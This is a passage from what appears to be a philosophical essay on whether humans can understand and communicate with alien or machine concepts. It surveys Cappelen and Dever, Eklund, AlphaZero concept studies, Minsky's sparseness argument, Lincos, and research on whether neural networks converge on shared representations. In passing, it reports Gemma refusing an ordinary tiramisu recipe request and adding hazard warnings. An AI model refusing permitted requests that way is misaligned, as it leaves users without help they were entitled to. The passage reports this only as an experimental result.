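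In this example we at least know that the AI is sorting things by whether they have some property, and we might learn the property from examples. Cappelen and Dever's harder case is an AI that makes maps and keeps redesigning its own methods. Its maps might drop ordinary geometry, mix space, time and politics in one layout, and use symbols that mean nothing on their own. Eventually people might not recognise them as maps. Writing in English doesn't guarantee familiar content either. Cappelen and Dever argue that a language model that produces "Lucie is high risk" could be using our words to express contents of its own.

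A follower of Quine and Davidson might answer that a translator can always find something to write in her dictionary. Cappelen and Dever reply that she might see an alien sort objects intelligently but in a way that matches none of her categories. She might also be dealing with an AI that has no beliefs or desires, in which case the usual method can't be applied.

Cappelen and Dever suggest two ways to communicate when translation fails. One, which they call bridging, is to find a content of ours that does a similar job to the alien one. On some theories, for example, "Ouch!" expresses pain without stating anything true or false. A listener who dealt only in statements couldn't translate it, but she could treat it as "I am in pain" and would rarely go wrong. Cappelen and Dever apply this to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being. An AI that lacks our concept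 of injury can't follow that law as we mean it, but it might have another concept that depends on facts about human flourishing, and we could state a rule using that concept.

The other way, integration, is to adopt the alien concept ourselves. Suppose a red light on the AI flashes whenever it detects its mysterious factor. We could define a new word, "gloobish", as "has the feature that the AI picks out when its red light flashes". Cappelen and Dever think this is too easy to be much use. We could similarly define "iliadic" as meaning whatever the opening words of the *Iliad* mean in Greek, and a person who knows no Greek still wouldn't understand those words.

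They would prefer "gloobish" to mean the feature itself, much as Putnam's word "elm" meant elms because other people could recognise them. It is less clear that we can defer to an AI in this way, because deferring to someone may involve respecting them and crediting them with knowledge, and it may not be appropriate to treat an AI in either way.

### What makes a state mean something

To borrow a word's meaning from an AI, we would have to know what gives the word its meaning when the AI uses it. A metasemantics is an account of what makes words or internal states mean what they do. According to the philosopher Saul Kripke, the name "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because a chain of uses leads from us back to him. Other philosophers explain meaning by speakers' intentions or by conventions.

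Cappelen and Dever think that these accounts describe how humans happen to use language, so an AI could have an alien metasemantics, in which something else determines what its words mean. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned largely from text that an organisation called Common Crawl had collected from the web. They suggest that what GPT-3 means by "snow is white" might depend on how Common Crawl extracted and stored that text. Even then, GPT-3 might mean exactly what we mean by it. It is also possible for an AI's words to have strange meanings when those meanings are determined in the same way as ours.

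If anything at all could give a state its meaning, then even rocks could talk. Cappelen and Dever imagine that Alex has a pet rock and claims it is saying that it's snowing. Beth objects that the rock has no intentions and takes part in no conventions. Alex answers that rocks work differently, and that what a rock says depends on where its quartz crystals are.

Cappelen and Dever explain what is wrong with this by comparing meaning to recessions. A society without money or banks could have a recession if bartering slowed down, but everybody needing a haircut couldn't be a recession. We can tell because we know that a recession is a slowdown in economic growth. Similarly, if a content is a condition under which something is true, whatever produces contents must be able to distinguish snowy days from dry ones, which the position of the quartz can't do.

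This answer doesn't help with an AI whose contents have no truth conditions. For that case, Cappelen and Dever consider what contents are for, a subject they call meta-metasemantics. They suggest that names refer through chains of use because such names help us pool information about distant things. They then imagine an AI that guides the global economy and has states we could describe as probabilities over strategies in certain games. We would have good reason to call these states contents if describing the AI this way helped us assess how well it was guiding the economy. If human and machine contents didn't even serve similar purposes, Cappelen and Dever would look for common ground one level further up, and they see no limit in principle to how many levels they might need.

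Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, doubts that this hierarchy exists. If something determines what words mean, something else determines that, and so on without end, the explanation is never complete. He prefers a single general theory of what determines meaning in any language, with theories of human and machine languages as special cases. This seems right. One law of gravity explains why stones fall more slowly on the Moon than on Earth, and no meta-law is needed. Cappelen and Dever could also accept Eklund's view without giving up much, because the general theory can include their point about what contents are for.

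Eklund adds that philosophers didn't need AI to discover that their theories were too narrow. Davidson had already imagined Swampman, an exact copy of a human who is formed by chance and so has no evolutionary history. If Swampman can think, not all thought gets its content from evolution. Eklund considers him a better example than an AI because he is so like us, whereas saying that an AI means something may only be a convenient way of speaking.

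### Alien structure

Eklund also separates three things that Cappelen and Dever call alien content. The AI that found a mysterious cause of early deaths may have an odd category, but it still applies a predicate to things, as someone who says "grue" does. Eklund reserves "alien" for languages that differ in structure. One such language might build its sentences from parts that are neither names nor predicates nor anything else in human grammar. Another might describe the world without using anything that is true or false.

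A language can look alien without being alien. In *The metaphysics of talking to aliens*, an essay for the Institute of Art and Ideas, Eklund discusses a language that Jorge Luis Borges invented, in which "The moon rose above the river" becomes "upward behind the onstreaming it mooned". The language is odd, but it is built around verbs, which we also have. Likewise, "Socrates Plato" isn't an English sentence, but speakers could agree that putting two names side by side means that the first thing is identical to the second.

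Language models learn by general methods, whereas Noam Chomsky holds that humans are born with structures specifically for language. Eklund speculates that the models' sentences might therefore look like English but have a different underlying structure. He admits that a general learner could still acquire English with its normal structure, and he thinks a different structure is a more serious possibility for a language that AIs developed for themselves.

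In *Alien Structure* (2024), Eklund extends the idea from language to the world. "Socrates is wise" presents the world as containing an object that has a property. Alien structure is whatever only a language with a different structure could present. Eklund believes that alien languages are possible chiefly because he sees no good reason to think otherwise, and he concedes that critics may be able to explain away every example so far. His reasoning is a fair challenge to anyone who calls such languages impossible, but it leaves us with very little idea of what one would be like.

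### Naming what we don't understand

One reply to Eklund is that we can name anything an alien can talk about. Suppose angels use the word "flurg" for some piece of alien structure. We can declare that "F" refers to whatever "flurg" refers to, and English can then represent it too. Eklund answers that we still wouldn't represent it "in the same way as the angels do" (quoted in Richardson 2026, *How to Speak an Alien Language*). If we let "A" mean that Socrates is wise, "A" will be true whenever "Socrates is wise" is true, but it won't represent an object as having a property.

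Richardson thinks a bolder announcement can solve this problem. A single letter can display structure if we agree on how to read it. For instance, the crossbar of the "A" could stand for Socrates and the rest for wisdom. So we could declare that "F" has the same logical form as "flurg", whatever that form is, as well as the same reference. Richardson accepts that this might be impossible in practice but sees nothing to rule it out in principle. He concludes that human languages can represent anything that any language can.

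An angel who hears a sentence with "flurg" in it has the thought that the sentence expresses, which Richardson calls direct understanding. We could understand the sentence only indirectly, by knowing facts about it, such as that it refers to what the angels are talking about. Richardson therefore defines an alien language as one that we could understand directly only by using mental abilities that human languages don't require, or by using familiar abilities in a fundamentally different way. A language that people could understand only by forming mental images might be an example.

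Richardson's announcement about "F" seems too easy. Declaring that a word has some unknown logical form doesn't tell anyone how to build sentences with it or what follows from them. An English speaker with "F" in her vocabulary would have to ask an angel whether each new thing was an F, just as we would have to check the red light to know whether something was gloobish. But Richardson is right to look at what the speaker can do, because a learner who can apply a concept correctly to new cases without the teacher has more than a name for it.

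### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

Researchers have tried this test with a machine as the teacher. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became stronger than any human player. Even so, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the patterns inside its network.

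In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and humans lack. They write M for what a machine knows and H for what humans know, so their target was M − H, the machine's knowledge that humans don't share. Their standard example is move 37 of the second Go game between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo's move took Lee and the commentators completely by surprise.

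AlphaZero's network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. The program also searches through possible continuations and chooses the one it rates best. Schut and colleagues assumed that it prefers the chosen line to a rejected one because of some concept, and that this concept corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. Write z⁺(t) for the list of numbers after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻(t) for the list after t moves of the rejected line. They looked for a vector v such that

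v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every t.

The product v · z measures how strongly a position shows the concept, so the chosen line must show it at least as strongly as the alternative line at every step. The inequality is reversed when a good plan works by avoiding something. Of the vectors that qualify, the method selects the one whose entries have the smallest total absolute value. This tends to leave most entries at zero, which keeps the concept simple.

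Many of the resulting vectors captured only a quirk of a single position or an idea that players already knew. To remove the quirks, Schut and colleagues tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final one. They showed this version positions that illustrated the concept, then tested it on new positions. This filter eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

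To remove familiar ideas, the researchers compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from human games. In one late layer of the network, AlphaZero's games produced patterns that varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the human games, although the positions were about equally varied. The researchers kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it better from the patterns produced by AlphaZero's games than from those produced by human games, which eliminated 27.1% of the remaining concepts. The comparison is an imperfect guide to what humans know, because it measures how AlphaZero's network responds to human games, and a grandmaster may have ideas that seldom appear on the board.

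Four of the world's best players then took the test: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player tried four puzzles per concept for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster (anonymous) | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson |
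|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together they got 13 of 52 answers right at first and 24 of 52 later. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, provoking a black pawn to advance, and then retreated it to the natural one. The advanced pawn left Black's king weaker, and in one line White could then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. The grandmaster called the idea "clever". The same player solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

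These results are encouraging but far from conclusive. The numbers are small, and the fourth player improved by only one puzzle. When Schut and colleagues taught the student network, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games for comparison, and it improved much less. They didn't make this comparison with the grandmasters, who may have learned what kinds of moves AlphaZero tends to play rather than the particular concepts. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it in another puzzle on the same concept afterwards.

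These concepts also may not have been very alien. Schut and colleagues think AlphaZero differs from human players largely in which ideas it treats as relevant. It gives less weight to the value of the pieces and more to space and activity. The grandmasters could discuss its plans in ordinary chess terms, so they may have been learning new combinations of concepts they already had. In the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut and colleagues say the concepts are difficult to label without oversimplifying them.

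### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues avoided the problem of labels by teaching with puzzles. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines need new words for each other's concepts. They accept that a long enough description in English might do instead, but point out that it would be awkward to describe a house every time we wanted to mention one. A word can also combine with other words, as "house" does in "houseboat".

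A new word also discourages us from assuming that we know what it means. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a unit in a neural network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give the machine's version of sentiment its own name, as a reminder that it probably differs from ours.

A language model first converts each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Hewitt and colleagues add a word that occurs in no existing text and give it an embedding. They collect requests that contain the word, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one, and adjust the embedding until the model favours the preferred answers. They change nothing else in the model, so it works exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

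They tried this on Gemma, a language model from Google. Two of their new words conveyed human concepts to it. One replaced "ensure" in requests for answers of a certain length, such as 600 to 1,000 words. In their test, Gemma never met the length requirements when the request used "ensure", but met them much more often with the new word. The other word asked for varied answers. When asked repeatedly to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen number, while ten random guesses would have a 69% chance. Gemma's guesses became far more varied with the new word.

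The researchers meant a third word to teach people one of the machine's concepts. They had Gemma write several answers to each request and score them, then trained the new word on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. The word then stood for the kind of answer Gemma rates highly. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. Asked for an "extremely not" good one, it refused to give a recipe and warned about hazardous ingredients. Gemma's scores averaged 3.8 for 50 "good" answers and 3.2 for 50 "not good" ones.

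The tiramisu example shows that the word can combine with ordinary English, since nobody had trained Gemma on "not good". But people learned from it that Gemma rates rich language highly and refusals poorly, which is easy to say in English. Hewitt and colleagues have shown that a trained word can change what a model does, but they haven't yet used one to teach people a concept they lacked. To someone who has just encountered it, the word is like "gloobish", a name for whatever the machine is responding to, and she has to study many answers before she can predict what the machine would call good.

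### Concepts that nobody could learn

M − H, the set of concepts that a machine has and humans lack, depends on how we define H. If H contains only the concepts people have now, it grows whenever a grandmaster learns a new concept from AlphaZero, so M − H can include concepts that people could learn. If H contains every concept people could ever understand, M − H contains only alien concepts in the strictest sense, those that people can never understand.

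Nobody knows how many concepts neural networks have that humans lack, but researchers in interpretability, the study of what a model's internal states represent and do, have to hope that these concepts don't matter much. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) state this hope as a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that humans can understand the algorithms that let neural networks generalise to cases they never saw in training. If this is true, few alien concepts can play an important part in how models behave on new cases. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that if it is false, the attempt to explain networks by their internal mechanisms is hopeless.

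Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a network can generalise only by finding regularities in its data, and that regularities make a shorter description possible. An explanation is one such short description. This is a reason to expect that a network that generalises contains something to explain, but not that people could follow the explanation. They note that a compressed computer file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand.

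The conjecture is also hard to test. We can't learn from the AlphaZero study how common unlearnable concepts are, because Schut and colleagues discarded any concept they couldn't teach to another network. A failed lesson wouldn't prove that a concept is unlearnable either. The four grandmasters still missed more than half of the puzzles after their lesson, but they had limited time and couldn't play out their own moves against AlphaZero to see what was wrong with them.

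## Reasons to expect that different minds share concepts

AlphaZero learned chess without seeing a human game, yet researchers found many human chess concepts in its network. Perhaps some concepts are so useful, or so easy to come across, that almost any capable learner will arrive at them. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (1985) predicted on these grounds that humans could converse with aliens if the aliens wanted to. He admitted that his two arguments, which he called economics and sparseness, were "very weak".

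### Things, causes and goals

Minsky used "intelligence" to mean the ability to solve hard problems fast. Evolution took, by his estimate, a trillion bird-years to arrive at flight, while human engineers needed only hundreds of person-years. Any fast problem-solver has limited space, time and materials, and he argued that it can manage them only if it has certain concepts.

A creature needs the concept of an object to learn. A scene with 50 features contains 2⁵⁰, or about a quadrillion, combinations of them. A creature that remembered only whole scenes would never meet the same one twice, so its experience would be useless. A creature that learns therefore has to group features into things that stay much the same from one scene to the next. It needs the concept of a cause to work out which of its actions will change which features. And because it can't try everything, it needs goals to tell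 whether it is making progress and to split a hard problem into easier ones.

Minsky thought that human grammar reflects these needs. Nouns stand for things and verbs for changes. We say "It soon will start to rain" because our minds look for something responsible even when nothing is. Clauses let us treat a whole thought as part of another, and he doubted that an alien without this ability could have general intelligence.

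An imaginary critic in the essay asks why aliens couldn't perceive the world as a single flowing whole. Minsky answers that the drawbacks would be too great. A memory that worked like a hologram would make it quick to check whether one picture contained another, but very hard to work out how two parts of a picture were related.

This is a good argument that a problem-solver must break the world into reusable parts, but it is less convincing about which parts. A creature that lived in the clouds of a gas planet might track currents and pressures and have little use for the concept of a solid body with edges. Minsky conceded that he could not prove that every intelligence must solve problems as we do, but said he knew of no other method as powerful.

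### Why arithmetic has no near neighbours

The second argument is about which ideas a mind will find first. According to Minsky's sparseness principle, when two fairly simple processes produce similar things, those things will usually be identical. He noticed this in an experiment with Turing machines, which are simple imaginary computers that move along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a list of rules.

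Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow examined the first few thousand possible machines, starting with those that had the shortest lists of rules. Some machines stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols one longer. Minsky expected any different way of counting to appear only among far more complicated machines, so a mind that built up from simple processes would find ours first.

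He had also tried to change arithmetic. After hearing at school that minus times minus is plus, he spent days trying to invent numbers with three signs instead of two. Every multiplication table he made either turned one and two into the same number or lost the signs. He invites the reader to try leaving out the number 4. Then 2 + 2 must be something else, say 5. But that makes 5, 7 and 9 even, and by the time we have repaired everything, we have the old numbers under new names. Merging two numbers fails too. If 139 and 145 are the same, then so are 0 and 6, and 4 + 5 equals 3. Mathematicians do use such systems, but no one could use this one to count more than five sheep.

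Minsky explained this rigidity by pointing out that very few short lists of rules exist, and that each has an enormous number of consequences. If we change one consequence of arithmetic, there is almost never another short list that produces the altered result.

A theorem that Minsky doesn't mention supports his argument. The usual axioms of arithmetic also fit some number systems that contain extra numbers larger than all the ordinary ones. In 1959 the logician Stanley Tennenbaum proved that if the numbers of such a system can be put in a list, no computer program can add them, and none can multiply them. So no one could calculate with these alternatives to ordinary arithmetic.

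Minsky also used sparseness to answer the worry that two people might mean different things by a word and never notice. One of the two meanings would probably be vastly more complicated, so both people would have learned the simpler one. This is a reasonable reply to Quine's argument from proxy functions as well.

One weakness of the experiment is that what counts as simple depends on the machine. Turing machines write strings of symbols, so it isn't surprising that lengthening a string is one of the first things they do. Machines that worked on pictures or chemical mixtures might do something else first. Minsky demonstrated sparseness only for arithmetic, and he only suspected that the same was true of objects, causes and goals. He warned that introspection can't tell us which of our ideas are simple, since standing on two feet feels easy to us but might astonish some aliens. He also allowed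 that both arguments might apply only to the early stages of a mind's development, while it is still concerned with survival and controlling its surroundings. Much more advanced aliens might care about things we couldn't understand.

The essayist Paul Graham (2022) proposes additions to Minsky's list in *Alien Truth*. He suggests that aliens would probably share Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, and would agree that a controlled experiment can justify more confidence in a hypothesis. He is unsure whether they would all understand justice.

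### Storms as alien minds

Stephen Wolfram's *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology* (2022) also starts from surveys of very simple programs but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. One of his favourites, rule 30, works on a row of black and white cells. If a cell and its right neighbour are both white, the cell takes its left neighbour's colour at the next step. Otherwise, it takes the opposite of its left neighbour's colour. The resulting pattern is so irregular that people use it to generate random numbers, and Wolfram says we don't understand even fairly basic things about it.

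Stephen Wolfram believes that almost any process whose behaviour isn't obviously simple carries out computations as sophisticated as those of a human brain. He calls this the Principle of Computational Equivalence. If he is right, a storm on Jupiter is as much an intelligence as we are, and the universe is full of alien minds that we haven't noticed because their computations are too different from ours for us to understand.

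Wolfram and Minsky disagree less than they seem to, because they use "intelligence" differently. Wolfram grants that we have no obvious way to ascribe purposes to the weather, and Minsky would say that a storm solves no problems, so a storm is not an example of a problem-solver that lacks the concept of a cause. But rule 30 does show that Minsky's survey was unrepresentative, since some very short programs do things that are neither trivial nor anything like counting. At most, sparseness is a reason to expect that we would share a few concepts with other problem-solvers. Wolfram expects something similar, because he thinks minds communicate through "robust concepts" that survive translation from one mind to another.

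### A language that teaches itself

If aliens share our arithmetic, we could use it to teach them a language. The Dutch mathematician Hans Freudenthal presented one in *Lincos* (1960), short for *lingua cosmica*. He designed it for radio broadcast as a long course of lessons, with a distinctive signal for each word. In the following simplified lesson in his style, each dot is a pulse, and A and B are two unfamiliar signals.

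| Signal | Intended meaning |
|---|---|
| ●● A ●●● B ●●●●● | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| ● A ●●● B ●●●● | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| ●●●● B ●● A ●● | 4 = 2 + 2 |

After two lines, a listener might think that B means "becomes". The third line suggests that B works in both directions, as an equals sign does. No number of examples could exclude a rule that matches addition up to a million and then differs, but Minsky's argument implies that a listener would think of ordinary addition first.

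Freudenthal went on from arithmetic to algebra and logic, and then to time. To teach the word for a second, he would send a signal and then state how long it lasted. He then introduced imaginary people who talk to each other. One asks another which number, multiplied by 4, gives 10. The answer "10/4" gets a word that means "bad", and "5/2" gets a word that means "good". Since the two fractions are equal, the recipient of the message is supposed to realise that "bad" doesn't mean "false".

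At this stage the method can show fewer examples. A radio signal can contain five pulses or last for three seconds, but it can't contain a person or a rabbit, which Quine's linguist could at least see. An alien who studied the conversation about fractions might decide that "good" means "in lowest terms", or "the exercise is over". Further conversations would rule out some of these guesses, but they too would be symbols exchanged by speakers the alien can't see. It would recognise a question or a word of approval only if it already had something like questions and approval in its own life. Freudenthal accepted this, and assumed that his listeners would resemble humans in their mental states and experiences.

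Minsky's intuition was that sparseness would support Lincos even in its lessons about social life. This is hard to believe for the concept of approval, which seems to have many rough substitutes. Minsky himself said that sparseness must fail at some point as ideas become more complicated.

### Communicating without agreeing on meanings

In *Universal Semantic Communication* (2008), the computer scientists Brendan Juba and Madhu Sudan asked when a user could get help from a powerful stranger who shares no language with her. They counted the communication as successful if the user achieved her goal, whatever the two sides thought the messages meant.

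Someone with a printer of unknown make could print a letter by trying different driver programs, each of which translates the letter into a different code, until the letter comes out. She wouldn't need to know what the code means, but she would need to recognise a printed letter.

Juba and Sudan's user tries every possible interpreter in turn, meaning every program that could turn her questions into signals and the stranger's signals into answers. She starts with the shortest programs and stops when an answer passes her test. For example, she may be unable to find the factors of an enormous number, but she can check any proposed factors by multiplying them.

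They proved that this can work for every problem in a class called PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. They also proved that it can't work for any problem outside that class. This is because a weak questioner can check a powerful stranger's answers to these problems and no others, sometimes by asking the stranger a long series of questions.

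The search can be impractically slow, because there are about a thousand interpreters ten bits long and about a quadrillion fifty bits long. Juba and Sudan showed that no method avoids this in general, because the stranger might respond only to a password. They also had to assume that the stranger stays willing to help no matter what nonsense the user has already sent, which may not be true of aliens.

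Minsky's arguments and this theory complement each other. If both sides already share simple concepts, a short interpreter is enough and the search for it may be quick. But if the user can't check whether she got what she wanted, as when she asks a stranger for wise advice, she can't tell a good interpreter from a bad one.

### Natural abstractions

Minsky expected minds to share concepts because of limits on the thinker. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has suggested that the structure of the world is another reason. *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (Wentworth 2021) starts from the observation that very little of what happens in one place matters far away. A balloon contains an astronomical number of molecules, but we need only a few numbers, such as its temperature and pressure, to predict its effect on its surroundings. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis,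 most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and a wide variety of minds would learn roughly the same ones.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a result about when one mind's concepts must be translatable into another's. It begins with Quine's problem that two thinkers can make identical predictions with completely different concepts. Suppose that two thinkers, Alice and Bob, read two newspapers, X₁ and X₂. Each paper reports who won yesterday's election and prints its own horoscope, unrelated to the other's. Alice's concept, Λ, is the winner, and it meets two conditions.

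- **Mediation:** once we know Λ, neither paper tells us anything more about the other. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** either paper alone is enough to work out Λ.

Bob may use any concept that also meets the first condition, meaning that it explains everything the two papers have in common. Suppose his concept didn't specify which of two candidates had won. The papers would be independent given his concept, so there would be some chance that they named different winners. But the papers always agree on the winner. Bob's concept must therefore specify who won, so Alice can recover her concept from his.

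The second condition is also necessary. Bob could take the full text of either paper as his concept, and Alice can be sure of recovering her concept in both cases only if each paper alone reveals it. Real concepts rarely meet the conditions exactly, but the theorem allows for small errors.

This theorem improves on the claim that useful concepts will probably be shared, but it guarantees less than translators might want. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob make the same predictions and agree on how to divide up what they observe, and a human and a bat may do neither. They also point out that many situations contain no concept that meets both conditions. And the theorem guarantees only that Bob's concept contains the information, not that anyone can easily extract it. If Bob stored the first newspaper in a secret code, his concept would still determine who won, but Alice would have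 to break the code to find out.

### Whether neural networks converge

Researchers can look inside artificial neural networks, so they can use them to test such ideas. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) claimed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained in different ways are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They named the hypothesis after Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and the networks learn a model of the reality that casts them.

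"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" describes three pressures that push neural networks towards similar representations of the world. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Larger networks are more likely to find the best one. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, which leaves fewer possibilities.

Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that the vision model represents most similarly, and the ten other captions that the language model represents most similarly to that picture's caption. The score is the fraction of the ten that match, and chance alone would give about 0.01. Better language models matched the vision models more closely, but the highest score was 0.16, or fewer than two matches in ten. Huh and colleagues left open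 whether 0.16 should count as a high score.

They also showed why convergence would happen in an idealised world. Some learners place two things close together to the extent that they occur together more often than chance, which we can measure by

K(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))].

If dogs appear in 10% of scenes, leads in 5% and both in 4%, they occur together eight times as often as they would by chance, so K is the logarithm of 8. If every event produced exactly one picture and one caption, K would be the same for pictures as for captions, and both learners would end up with the same arrangement. But a picture can have many captions, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that no picture means "I believe in the freedom of speech".

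Huh and colleagues found that language models trained only on text learn similarities between colour words that roughly match how similar the colours look to people. A model can therefore learn from text alone some of the structure of experience that Nagel hoped to describe to creatures who lack that experience.

### Tests of the Platonic hypothesis

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found a problem with this evidence: large networks can look alike for statistical reasons. Networks that use more numbers to represent each item score higher on some measures even when the data are unrelated, and networks with more layers offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the captions and counted only the similarity above what shuffling produced. The correlation between a language model's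 ability and its similarity to vision models then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one measure of overall arrangement, but stayed near 0.85 on the measure that counts shared neighbours. They concluded that networks are converging on which things are neighbours, but not on how far apart things are. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can itself remove convergence in overall arrangement, so they regard that question as open.

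Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubted even the agreement about neighbours. With only 1,024 pictures to choose from, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. Given more choice, a vision model might pick a car in the same pose and a language model a caption about the same make of car. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The greater difficulty of the test doesn't fully explain the drop, since pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. When they compared the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, the agreement between vision and language held steady, so the two kinds of model share broad categories but differ in the details.

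They also reported that recent language models no longer match vision models more closely as they improve at reasoning and knowledge tests. The captions may be part of the reason. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that the trend continues for newer models if the captions are detailed and accurate. Even then, vision and language models scored just over 0.3, well below the score of about 0.5 for two models of the same kind.

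How similar two networks are also depends on the standard used to compare them. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that a loose enough standard makes almost any two networks match on a limited sample, while a strict one requires them to share the same distances, which networks of different sizes generally can't do. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that the hypothesis lacks an account of what determines the content of a network's states. Two networks' states can have the same structure and still represent different things.

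### Translation without a dictionary

Some networks are alike enough that a computer can learn to translate between them without matched examples. A text-embedding model turns a passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Two such models give the same passage completely different lists. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a translator on a million lists from one model and a million from another, with no passage appearing in both sets.

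The translator's output had to be indistinguishable from real lists in the target code. A list translated there and back also had to match the original, and passages that were close together before translation had to stay close together. To test the translator, Jha and colleagues had it translate the first model's list for a new passage, then looked for the closest match to the result among 8,192 lists from the second model.

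| Test | How often the nearest match was the right passage |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text, like the training passages | 82% to 100% |
| Medical records | 1% to 100% |
| To or from CLIP, a model trained partly on images | 0% to 72% |

The results varied with the pair of models. A random guess would be right about once in 8,000 tries, so many of the poor results were still far better than chance. The translator also needs a lot of data. For one pair, it was right 81% of the time with 50,000 lists from the first model, but only 1% of the time with 10,000.

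This is harder than radical translation in one respect, because the translator never observes the situations in which people speak. But both models had learned from human writing, and the test passages were in English, which made the task easier. Quine's linguist would also have had a much easier job if she had known that the locals were discussing the same subjects as people at home.

### How much comes from shared data

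The same doubt applies to most of the evidence for convergence. Language models learn from overlapping collections of web pages. Vision models learn largely from photographs of things people found worth looking at, usually centered in the frame. Koepke and colleagues say that agreement on broad categories is what we should expect from overlapping internet data. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) explains that convergence is stronger evidence of a shared world when the training data differ, and strongest when they are of different types. But pictures and captions from the web come from the same people, even though they are different types of data.

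Similar designs may also make models more alike. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared trained language models with untrained copies that had random settings. On one common measure, the untrained networks were more similar to each other (0.864) than the trained ones were (0.612). An untrained network has no model of reality, so high similarity alone isn't evidence of one. But similar designs don't explain why a vision model and a language model represent cars similarly, since both learn that category through training.

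AlphaZero is better evidence in this respect, because it had no human games to copy. But it learned only from playing a game that people invented, and the researchers were looking for concepts that people already had. A more informative experiment would compare a network trained on human photographs with one trained on recordings from a robot that wandered at random, or on other data that no human had selected. Until someone does this on a large scale, the existing results make it likely that learners who study the human world will form similar broad categories. They are much weaker evidence that aliens would form them too.

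### Proofs written by machines

Minsky expected the most agreement in mathematics, and in 2026 AI systems began to prove theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for years. One was the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. The proof passed a check by Lean, a program that verifies every step, and Scott Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had also gone through the proof and understood it.

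Checking a proof is different from understanding it. Lean checks a proof using only the axioms and the rules of inference, and it would accept a correct proof that no human could follow. A proof is therefore an ideal message for Juba and Sudan's user, who can test it without trusting the sender. But people who understand a proof also see why it works and what else they could do with it.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026) refutes a standard assumption about how long it takes to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero. An AI model found the original proof. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened it, which they could hardly have done without understanding its ideas.

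These cases show that an AI can find mathematics that is new to people and that people can learn. They are limited evidence about alien minds, because the models learned from mathematics that humans wrote, including human definitions, notation and judgments about which questions are worth asking. A system that started from axioms alone, as AlphaZero started from the rules of chess, would be a better test. Its proofs might be about numbers and shapes, as Minsky would predict, or about structures that human mathematicians have not thought worth naming.

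## Working out what an unfamiliar mind believes and wants

We usually need some idea of what a speaker believes and wants before we rely on what they say. A stranger who tells us that a bridge is safe may be mistaken, or may want to harm us. A machine's proof is an exception, because a mathematician can check it without knowing what the machine believes or wants.

### Solving for Karl

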